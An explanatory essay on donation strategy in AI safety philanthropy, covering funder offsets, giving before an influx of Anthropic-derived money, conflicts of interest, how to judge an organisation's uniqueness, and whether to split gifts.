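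GiveWell had to negotiate how much of a gift to offset when a donor told it privately about a planned $1 million donation to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought the charity should receive at most $6.3 million, and the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had offset the whole gift, it would have sent the charity $1 million less and the total would have stayed at $6.3 million. If the donor had not told GiveWell until the giving season ended, the total would have been $7.3 million. They settled on a target of $6.8 million, so the gift added $500,000 and GiveWell offset the other half (φ = 0.5). One reader proposed averaging the $6.3 million and $7.3 million outcomes, weighted by the money that GiveWell and the donor each controlled, which would have given a target of about $6.5 million and a φ of nearly 0.8.

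Two weeks later, GiveWell extended the compromise to other donors in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* (2014). The policy covered money that people had given GiveWell to allocate at its discretion. If a donor disagreed with its funding target for a charity, GiveWell would raise that target by half the donor's gift. It was reluctant to cancel out a gift just because the donor rated a charity more highly than it did, but much less reluctant if the charity had run out of good uses for money. A reader replied that the policy made him more likely to wait until after the giving season to donate, which it was meant to discourage.

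The offset can also build up over several years. A long-standing supporter told GiveWell that all donations are eventually fungible, because a charity that receives too much one year will probably be recommended less the next. GiveWell said this had happened to the Against Malaria Foundation between 2011 and 2013.

### When a small gift attracts a large one

A large funder may instead give more because others have given, which makes φ negative. If the funder adds 50 cents for each donated dollar, φ is −0.5. With *v* at 1 and *w* at 0.5 as before, each donated dollar is worth 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25.

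Donations are most likely to attract a grant from a large funder when the funder knows little about the organisation. A funder with too few staff might look at a group because its list of donors is growing. A gift might also keep the group running until the funder has time to decide. Once the funder has assessed the group and set a budget for it, another $1,000 gives it little evidence of the group's quality and mostly reduces the group's need for funding. Donations can therefore help a group get its first large grant and later reduce the size of its second.

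A single small gift rarely has much influence on other funders. For a $1,000 donation to attract an expected $500, it would need, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500,000 grant. That is plausible for a new group with five donors, but less plausible for MIRI, with 350. Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million gift after MIRI's fundraiser may have been a response to the donations as a whole, but even then no ordinary donor could claim much of the credit.

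### Giving before the new money arrives

A donor can avoid some offset by giving before other funders have money to spend. Jeff Kaufman argued for this in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He usually gives away half of what he earns, but in December 2025 he was considering giving from his savings too. Many Anthropic employees shared his broad outlook on charity, and a stock market listing might soon give them billions of dollars to donate. The organisations he most wanted to support might then be short of capacity instead of money, since programmes take time to grow. Money would do more good before the listing, especially if it helped organisations prepare for the later donations.

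In Kaufman's example, he has $200,000 to donate, and others will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives $100,000 each year, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives everything now, it gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Moving the second $100,000 forward raises this year's funding by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%.

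If every 1% rise in funding did the same amount of good, a dollar this year would be worth about nine times as much as a dollar next year. This assumes the charity's opportunities stay the same while its income grows tenfold. If it also had ten times as much good work to pay for, a later dollar would be worth as much as an early one. The more early gifts help organisations grow, the more useful later money becomes.

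The value of a donation also depends on when the charity spends it. Suppose the charity puts Kaufman's money in reserve, and next year's donors give only enough to bring the charity up to the total they would have aimed for anyway. He has then only saved those donors money, and his gift is worth whatever they do with the savings. To gain much from giving early, he needs the charity to spend the money early as well.

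Large funders can move money between years, which could remove the advantage of giving early. If Coefficient Giving expected much larger donations from others in 2027, it could have spent more in 2025 and less later, until the last dollar did as much good in each year. But a shortage of grantmakers also limited its spending. Its spending on AI safety was set to roughly triple in 2026, which suggests it hadn't already evened out the value of the last dollar across years. It did speed up later. In July 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said Coefficient might grow a lot, partly "because we want to spend faster in response to these trends", as KSL reported.

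The new donors may also never give the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Some AI safety groups had counted on grants promised by the Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022 along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic gifts would be safer in one respect, because donations of legitimately earned stock could not be clawed back as Future Fund grants were, even if AI companies lost most of their value.

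Kaufman noted that Anthropic's employees might want to fund different things from him. A donor therefore has to predict where the new money will go as well as how much there will be. If an organisation won't receive any of it, the marginal value of a donation to that organisation won't fall when the money arrives, so there is no special reason to give early.

### How the forecast compared with events

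The listing happened about seven months earlier than the prediction market Kaufman cited had forecast, and at about five times the valuation he used.

| | In Kaufman's post, December 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's listing | Median forecast of June 2027 | November 2026 |
| Its valuation | $300 billion | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price |
| Growth in giving | Tenfold, in an example | AI safety funders expect to give about three times as much as in 2025 |

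Manifund's estimates for the funders it tracks add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient accounts for about half of the increase. Little of the increase can have come from the listing, because most of the wealth it created had not yet reached any charity.

The co-founders' pledges of 80% of their equity were worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, but they are not binding, and their value changes from day to day. At the opening price of $111.50, reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the pledges would be worth about $150 billion. The shares fell as low as $80.01 within about a week, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock market site, and at that price the pledges would be worth about $108 billion.

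Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, to its Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company said the commitment was subject to stockholder approval and that its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly. It is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so putting shares into it does not give them to a charity. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares, including those pledged by founders and employees, will go to the "public good".

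Limits on selling and giving away shares, which last until spring 2027 for many employees, delay the money further. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. They must then set the amount, price and date of each sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. The founders face restrictions for up to 365 days, so much of the largest pledge may be the last to become available, although Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

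A donor who hears that "billions are coming to AI safety" needs to know how far the money has got:

| Stage | Examples | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged stock | The founders' $112 billion; about $23 billion from employees, plus the company's match | The donors must transfer the shares |
| Company fund | About $70 billion in the Public Benefit Fund | The fund must decide what to pay for |
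| Donor-advised fund | Shares or cash that employees have already given away | The donor must choose a charity |
| Received | Donations in a charity's own account | The charity must spend them |

Money in a donor-advised fund may stay there for years. UA.News, summarising TechCrunch's reporting, warns that this could limit the early effect of employees' gifts. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs such funds for Anthropic employees, expects them to give faster than earlier generations did, though he has a business interest in saying so. No public total exists for what employees have already sent to AI safety organisations.

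The expectation of new money has affected giving in global health. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, citing the prospect of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". The money came from Coefficient, not Anthropic's staff, so this is an example of a large funder giving sooner, as the first objection predicted. Coefficient also said much of the future funding depended on very volatile assets.

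GiveWell lowered its standard for global health grants from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient lowered its standard from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000. If those standards reflect the value of the last dollar, that value fell by a quarter at GiveWell and by half at Coefficient. This supports Kaufman's claim that money does more good before a large influx of funding, although the drop is far smaller than the ninefold difference in his example. The drop could be larger in AI safety, which has fewer organisations able to absorb money quickly, but nobody has measured it.

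GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households by mobile phone and supplies phones for about $15 to people who don't have one. To prepare for growth, it found investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for many more phones. An AI safety group could prepare in a similar way by training people to supervise new researchers.

Kaufman was right about the direction and, at least on paper, too cautious about the size. Donors who followed his advice in December 2025 gave organisations more than a year to grow before most employees could donate their shares. His argument still applies in December 2026, but it is weaker because AI safety funding has already tripled and the best uses of early money may already be funded.

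### Groups the new money may pass over

Anthropic's employees will often choose among organisations that could affect their employer's business. Transformer judged that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would probably receive little money from sales of Anthropic stock. Employees who give away some shares usually keep others, and a successful campaign to halt AI development would probably make the shares they keep worth much less.

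The worry extends to grantmakers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for helping AI companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down, which critics see as motivated reasoning.

Offset could make grantmakers more cautious, too. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives to a research institute, and a large funder responds by moving 60% of that amount from the institute to a campaign against Anthropic. If she values the campaign at *w* = −0.5 because she thinks it does harm, each dollar she donates is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to her. A grantmaker who advises both her and other clients might avoid recommending the campaign to anyone. Organisations might also soften their criticism in the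 hope of future gifts, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

Some funding gaps result from restrictions on giving, whatever the funders' motives. Anthropic matches employees' gifts only to 501(c)(3) charities, so an employee has to expect a 501(c)(4) lobbying organisation to do several times as much good per dollar for it to compete with a charity matched at 3:1. The Public Benefit Fund's shares cannot pay for lobbying or political giving either.

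Evaluators of AI models face a different problem, because they may have to turn the money down. In February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, recommended that leading developers pay independent bodies to review their safety claims. It required that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute are obvious candidates. But Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees have close social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to potential reviewers. A reviewer that depended on their gifts might hesitate to publish findings that would lower Anthropic's share price. A reviewer that refused their gifts would still have to decide whether to accept grants from a pooled fund they had contributed to.

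There is also evidence against the worry. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave MIRI $10 million despite its call for a worldwide halt. However, he no longer had the usual conflict of interest, because he and his wife had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit the year before, reportedly to avoid profiting from it personally. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation match, and each chooses which charities to support, so just a few of them could cover a small campaign group's budget. Coefficient may have turned PauseAI US down because it thought the work was weak, and Elmore's accusation doesn't show which explanation is right.

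Offset can also help the groups that employees avoid. If employees pay for more technical research, Coefficient and other funders can cut their grants for it and spend more on evaluators or campaigners. This works only if those funders want to support such groups.

There is most reason to expect a funding gap at lobbying groups, which the match excludes, and at evaluators that refuse the money on principle. There is less reason to expect one at critics of AI companies in general. MIRI may receive little from Anthropic's staff, but its reserves roughly tripled after its 2025 fundraiser, so a small group with no large backer may need an outside donor's money more. Nobody can test the claim about employees' preferences until employees have been free to give for a while. Some donors have urged organisations to publish the share of their income that comes from people with large holdings in AI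 companies. This would help, although gifts through donor-advised funds can be anonymous.

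## How funders judge whether an organisation's work is unique

Donors who look for groups that large funders pass over often also say they chose a particular group because nobody else does its work. To judge that claim, a funder needs to ask how much of the work others would do if the group closed, how well they would do it, and how soon.

Suppose an institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If it closed, other groups would take over 80% of the tests and do them three-quarters as well, but would need six months to start. Over the next two years, they would replace 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 45%, of the institute's work. The work's substitutability, *s*, is then 0.45, on a scale from 0 (unique work, none of which others would replace) to 1 (work that others would replace completely).

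Whether an organisation's work is unique is a separate question from whether its topic is neglected. A group can be irreplaceable in a well-funded topic or duplicate another group's work in a neglected one. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that donors should move money from research charities to political advocacy, which has far less funding. Even if that's right, it doesn't help donors choose between advocacy groups.

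A difference in style counts towards a group's uniqueness only when it changes who listens. If one think tank writes long reports and another writes short memos, but the same officials get the same advice from both, either could replace the other.

Funders rarely see what happens when a group closes, but the Long-Term Future Fund is a recent case. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* called the fund "one of the only organizations" that paid early-stage safety researchers outside the major labs, helped people move into the field, gave money independently of AI companies and moved quickly on unusual projects. It put the cost of doing this properly at well over $1 million a year. By the time the fund closed in August 2026, BlueDot Impact and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were also making quick grants, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says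 the fund's successor also aims to answer applicants quickly. The claim to be nearly alone may therefore have been out of date by then, even if it was right when made. It's hard to tell whether anyone has taken over the more unusual projects, because people who go without a grant leave little public record.

### What uniqueness is worth

Suppose a topic that receives *T* million dollars in all produces 10·ln(1 + *T*) units of good, where ln is the natural logarithm. The total keeps rising with *T*, but more and more slowly. Additional money does good at a rate of 10/(1 + *T*) units per million:

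- Two similar groups share $4 million in one topic, so the rate there is 10/5, or 2.
- A single group has $1 million in another topic, so the rate there is 10/2, or 5.

These rates apply to small gifts. The rate falls as funding grows, so an extra million would add about 1.8 units in the first topic and 4.1 in the second.

If the topics matter equally, a small gift to the only group working on its topic does two and a half times as much good. But it may be the only group because its topic matters less.

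| Importance of the lone group's topic | Rate in the crowded topic | Rate for the lone group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 5 |
| Half | 2 | 2.5 |
| A quarter | 2 | 1.25 |

The lone group is the better choice only if its topic matters at least 40% as much as the crowded one.

Michael Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, reasons in much the same way about work to make advanced AI good for animals. If there is an 80% chance that an AI that serves humans well will also be good for animals, there is a 20% chance of a bad outcome, yet the problem gets much less than 20% of the funding AI safety gets. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there, the next dollar may do more good if spent on the animal problem. Dickens nevertheless gave to AI safety advocacy, partly because the kinds he favours are also highly neglected, "perhaps even more so". A donor's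 answer can therefore depend on how broadly they define the topic.

Most groups overlap only partly. Take a group with $1 million beside another with $3 million, and count a share *s* of the second group's money as if it paid for the first group's work. The rate for the first group is then

10/(1 + 1 + 3*s*).

This is 2 when *s* is 1, about 2.9 when *s* is 0.5, and 5 when *s* is 0. Halving the overlap from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the value of a gift by only 43%. If this group's work matters half as much as work in the crowded topic, a gift to it is worth more than the crowded topic's 2 only when *s* is below one-sixth.

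The logarithmic curve is a convenient assumption, and some topics will not follow it. If work on a topic needs $5 million before it achieves anything, and the only group working on it has $1 million, a small gift to that group could be a very poor use of money.

### From uniqueness to priority

The argument for favouring unique work runs as follows:

1. If the group closed, others would replace little of its work.
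2. The work does a good deal of good.
3. Additional work on a subject usually does less good than the work before it, so a subject with one small group gains more from another dollar than a subject with many.
4. The group would spend another dollar on the work that nobody else does.
5. Funders should therefore prefer this group to equally capable groups that others could replace.

Donors easily overlook whether the next dollar would fund the unique part of an organisation's work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) ranks Lightcone Infrastructure first of all the groups he reviews (he discloses long ties to it) and thinks it would be a serious mistake to let LessWrong or Lightcone's conference campus close. He also suggests that Lightcone could use larger sums to pay off its mortgage and buy neighbouring buildings. A donor whose money would go to those buildings should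 assess the value of buying them, even if LessWrong is irreplaceable.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* tries to measure what the next grant would change. An employee of FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, ran the tool on 18 funding proposals that were open at the end of July 2026. For each, it estimated the chance of a stated outcome by the end of 2028, both if a donor gave nothing and if the donor gave the full amount requested.

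| Group | Outcome | Full request | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US sign its statements | $1M | 39% | 70% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Tarbell Center | Official proceedings cite journalism it supported, twice | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

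Mowshowitz calls the Tarbell Center, which funds fellowships for journalists who cover AI, "pretty unique". But if the forecast is right, the centre will probably reach this outcome with or without the gift. The tool allows for other donors stepping in, but it doesn't account for the possibility that another group would have achieved the same thing. If other campaigners would have persuaded the same parliamentarians, the 31-point gain for ControlAI overstates what the world gains. The tool also produced the estimates without contacting any of the applicants, and the outcomes differ too much in importance for anyone to rank the groups by their estimated gains.

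### Work that others may have judged poor

An organisation may be the only one doing its work because others considered the work and decided against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this should worry someone who is about to go ahead. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, and each misjudges its value by a random amount. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if just one of them overestimates its value by enough.

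In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With *N* people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth when there are more people.

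A grant to a campaign that might turn officials against AI safety fits this model well, because one willing funder may be enough to start it. A grant to a useless group also fits if the funder counts the good the money would have done elsewhere as a loss. SFF's S-process is vulnerable to this problem because one excited evaluator can be enough to secure a grant, although the evaluators discuss their disagreements first.

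Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, or estimate the step's value assuming that everyone else has judged it less favourably. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, two people should each act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. Many good things also began with one person whom others thought mistaken.

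How much a donor should worry depends on whether other funders have examined the group. Suppose half of all unusual proposals are sound, and funders who study them reject 40% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. Suppose also that the next million donated to the lone group is worth 5 if its work is sound and nothing if it isn't.

| What two other funders did | Chance that the work is sound | Expected rate |
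|---|---|---|
| Neither looked at it | 50% | 2.5 |
| One studied it and declined, and the other copied the decision | 33% | 1.7 |
| Both studied it independently and declined | 20% | 1.0 |

If the groups in the crowded topic are certainly sound, with a rate of 2, the lone group is the better choice only when nobody has looked at it. Mowshowitz similarly thinks large donors have probably already funded the best opportunities that are easy to recognise, so a donor should be suspicious of an obvious one that is still unfunded. But he calls it "a great trade" if the donor knows that others have not heard of the group.

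Donors can often infer less from the absence of a grant than it seems. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the camp's side explained that it had not applied to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, because none of the funder's grant programmes fitted. Explicit criticism is more informative, but the critic may have an interest. Under Dickens's post *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), a commenter who was seeking funding for another group called PauseAI US likely to do more harm than good. The criticism may still be right, but a donor would want to hear it from someone with nothing to gain.

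### Overlap, labels and comparison

Overlap between organisations can be useful because one may catch mistakes that the other misses. Suppose an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous AI model 20% of the time. If a second evaluator has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance that both clear the model is 4%. If both use the same tests and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%. A funder should therefore ask how organisations work as well as what they work on. A second organisation also makes it less likely that closures will end the work. If each of the two has a 10% chance of closing next year, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is 1%.

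Any group looks unique if someone describes it narrowly enough. Dickens planned to give PauseAI US $40,000 largely because he thought it did two things that almost nobody else did. The number of alternatives he identifies depends on the description:

- For letter-writing campaigns on particular AI bills in the United States, he found only PauseAI US.
- For online pages that help people contact their representatives about AI, MIRI and ControlAI have them too.
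- For street protests, he named one other American group, Stop AI, whose more disruptive tactics he distrusted.
- For persuading Congress to act on AI, he discussed half a dozen organisations.

The narrow description is fair if the benefit comes from that specific activity. Dickens's earlier cost-effectiveness analysis had found such messaging campaigns valuable, and he checked whether MIRI and ControlAI already ran them, which is more evidence than most claims of uniqueness offer. But if the aim is to change votes in Congress, a lobbyist's meeting may partly replace a hundred letters, and *s* is well above zero. He also gave PauseAI US's lack of support from grantmakers as a reason. The Future of Life Institute later gave it a grant, which made the group less neglected but did not affect how unique its work was.

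A sole supplier is also harder to assess, because a funder can't compare it with anyone. Mowshowitz knows of nobody else who does the work of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war. He questioned it at length as an SFF evaluator in 2021 and funded it, but four years later he wrote that essentially all his concerns and unknowns remained. He found it easier to judge Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for new alignment researchers. A breakdown of where its fellows went showed that most found positions needing no further charitable support, so he thought it a better bet than many similar programmes, a comparison he couldn't make for ALLFED.

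Funders who reward uniqueness may also get less of what they want. Mowshowitz warns donors against paying only when a key project would otherwise be in trouble, because this rewards organisations for putting their best work at risk instead of protecting it. Similarly, funding only work that no one else does could give a group a reason to exaggerate its differences and discourage newcomers. Forethought planned to do the opposite in 2026 with some of its work on AI-enabled coups. It intended to hand its research on weaknesses in the command of autonomous weapons to better-placed organisations and look for people to work on important problems that nobody had yet defined well.

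### Splitting money or giving it all to one group

A large funder with several good candidates should divide its money so that the next dollar would do equal good at each of them. SFF's software does this using its evaluators' marginal value curves.

Return to the crowded topic with $4 million and the lone group with $1 million, and suppose the lone group's topic matters half as much. The starting rates are 2 and 2.5. A large funder has $5 million to give:

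| How the funder spends $5M | Units of good added |
|---|---|
| All to the lone group | 6.3 |
| All to the crowded topic | 6.9 |
| $3M to the crowded topic, $2M to the lone group | 8.2 |

The lone group has the higher marginal value at the start, but giving it all the money is the worst of the three options. The best split gives the crowded topic more of the money, and the next million is then worth 1.25 in either place.

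A donor with $10,000, by contrast, would hardly change either rate, so they should give all of it to the lone group. Splitting it evenly would do 10% less good. In *Giving your all*, published in Slate, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued more generally that individuals should choose one charity instead of spreading their gifts. If fighting hunger is the best use of a donor's first $100, it's also the best use of the second $100, because the problem is nearly as large after the first gift as before.

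*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small sum does the most good when all of it goes to the charity with the highest marginal value. If the good done depends smoothly on how much each charity receives, the total effect is approximately each gift multiplied by that charity's marginal value, all added together. The proof holds only if the sum is small and the effects are smooth, and either condition can fail. *Philanthropic diversification* notes exceptions for very large gifts and very small charities. Dickens's $40,000 was about 13% of what PauseAI US had planned to spend in 2025, so his last $10,000 might have done noticeably less there than his first.

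Splitting a $10,000 gift between charities barely changes the risk that the AI safety field as a whole fails, because the gift is a tiny part of total spending on AI safety. Many people say they want to spread the risk because they don't know which charity is best, but investors spread their savings because one failure could ruin them. If a donor's best estimate is that one group does more good per dollar, doubt about that estimate is a reason to investigate further, not to give half the money to the group that looks worse. If the two look equally good, splitting makes no difference.

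The need to coordinate is a better reason for donors to split their gifts. Suppose 500 people with $10,000 each read the same guide in the same week and all give to the lone group. Each has reasoned correctly from the figures, but together they have given $5 million and produced the worst outcome in the table. They would do better if the group published a running total, so that later donors could see the gap closing. If donors can't see what the others are giving, each could send 60% to the crowded topic and 40% to the lone group, which gives the best split.

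*AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that the Secure AI Project, which advocates for safety rules, wants more individual donors at any amount because they show a broader base of support. If so, the first $100 from a new donor is worth more to it than the next $100 from the same person. Someone with $10,000 could give it $100 and send the other $9,900 to their first choice.

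In *On giving to charity*, the journalist Felix Salmon rejected another of Landsburg's assumptions, that people have a fixed sum to divide among charities. Someone who gives $50 to a friend's appeal might otherwise have spent it on dinner. That is a good reason not to turn the friend down, but it doesn't help a donor who has already set aside $10,000 and needs to decide where to send it.

### Uniqueness in published reviews

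Mowshowitz explains his reasons for each group, so readers can see how much weight he gives to uniqueness. He drew on his work as an SFF evaluator in 2024 and 2025, and gave each group a confidence level. "High" means he knew enough to be confident that the group was at least a good choice.

| Group | Work | His view of the alternatives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology policy from the political right | "A unique opportunity" to reach Republicans | High |
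| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research for governments | Only one other solid link to Republicans | High |
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls about AI | Few others would ask the questions | High |
| CivAI | Demonstrations of AI risks | Few other good candidates | Medium |
| ALLFED | Food after a nuclear war | None that he knows of | Medium |
| Center for Long-Term Resilience | British policy on AI and biological risks | Many, often with very strong cases | Low |
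| CEELAR | Lodging and support for people starting projects | Less unique than it used to be | Low |

Uniqueness clearly counts in a group's favour here. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with two of the Foundation for American Innovation's best-known staff on important questions, but recommends it partly because hardly anyone else can argue for AI safety from within the American right. Uniqueness alone doesn't earn his highest confidence, though. He also has high confidence in Timaeus and Simplex, which both do interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models). The table doesn't show how often he turns unique groups down, because he leaves out any group he considers a poor use of the next dollar.

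Some of the groups he describes as having few alternatives are alternatives to each other. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Foundation for American Innovation both reach Republicans and are strong on AI chip regulation. CivAI and Palisade Research both demonstrate what AI systems can do, though CivAI concentrates on nearer-term threats. Funding one group in such a pair somewhat weakens the case for funding the other.

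Whether an organisation's work seems unique also depends on what a reviewer compares it with. The SFF evaluator who estimated a higher funding bar for neglected groups in 2024 called the Center for Long-Term Resilience the leading British think tank on AI safety, and suggested that donors outside the United States look at groups in their own countries. Mowshowitz compared the think tank with policy groups everywhere and questioned how much influence Britain has elsewhere. Both could be right about the think tank and still disagree about its priority, because they differ on how much British policy matters.

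How replaceable an organisation is also depends on the funder. As an SFF evaluator, Mowshowitz refused to fund any organisation that would pass the money on to others. He considered such organisations completely replaceable because he could send the money directly to groups he liked. He still thought they were reasonable choices for individuals, since they can make small, well-aimed grants and save a donor a great deal of time.

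### Two funders and one camp

An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund reviewed AI Safety Camp's plans for its 2023 edition and recommended against a grant, but SFF later made the camp a matching pledge.

The Long-Term Future Fund's evaluator thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but he judged the new edition mainly by its research leads and their teams. He found most of them much weaker than in past years and was excited about only a small fraction. He considered funding those teams alone. In the online debate about the camp's future, he said his main reason for not supporting the camp was his doubts about one organiser. Another organiser replied that she would not have rejected any of the projects this colleague had accepted.

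AI Safety Camp tells donors that SFF's pledge shows confidence in its approach and track record. It may, but the confidence could be a single evaluator's, and the pledge covers a later edition than the one the Long-Term Future Fund turned down. The camp also quotes Mowshowitz's conditional praise from 2024, that if he backed any programme of this type he would start there. In 2025 he still rated the camp highly but doubted that the field needed more programmes to bring in new people. He thought the camp was better than its substitutes but was not sure that the whole category deserved more money.

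People who know the camp also disagree about whether another programme could replace it. In January 2024, Thomas Kwa commented on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the camp's appeal when it was short of money. He wrote that MATS had become better and more prestigious, so the camp probably no longer attracted the best people. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. A 2022 participant replied that the camp wasn't trying to do what MATS does, and that MATS could not have replaced it for them.

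Both can be right, because *s* differs between participants. It is high for a strong candidate whom MATS would accept, and low for someone in India who can join only a remote programme. On Manifund, the camp also says it is different because it starts projects in directions other funders neglect, from the limits of controlling AI to campaigns to slow it down. But when few researchers want to work on a project, its organiser may take that as a sign of neglect and an evaluator may take it as a sign of weakness. A donor who likes only some of the projects can now earmark a gift of $5,000 or more for an area of work, though the camp could offset this by moving its other money.

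The Long-Term Future Fund's evaluator guessed that it would be slightly better for the camp to close, and hoped that someone else would start something similar. A former participant preferred to keep a programme that worked than wait for a better one. Suppose a replacement would do 1.5 times as much good as the camp but could start only if the camp closed. Closing the camp would then do more good only if the chance of a replacement were above 67%, and the chance would need to be higher still if the replacement were delayed. A funder could learn more by asking recent participants where else they had applied and what they would have done without the camp.
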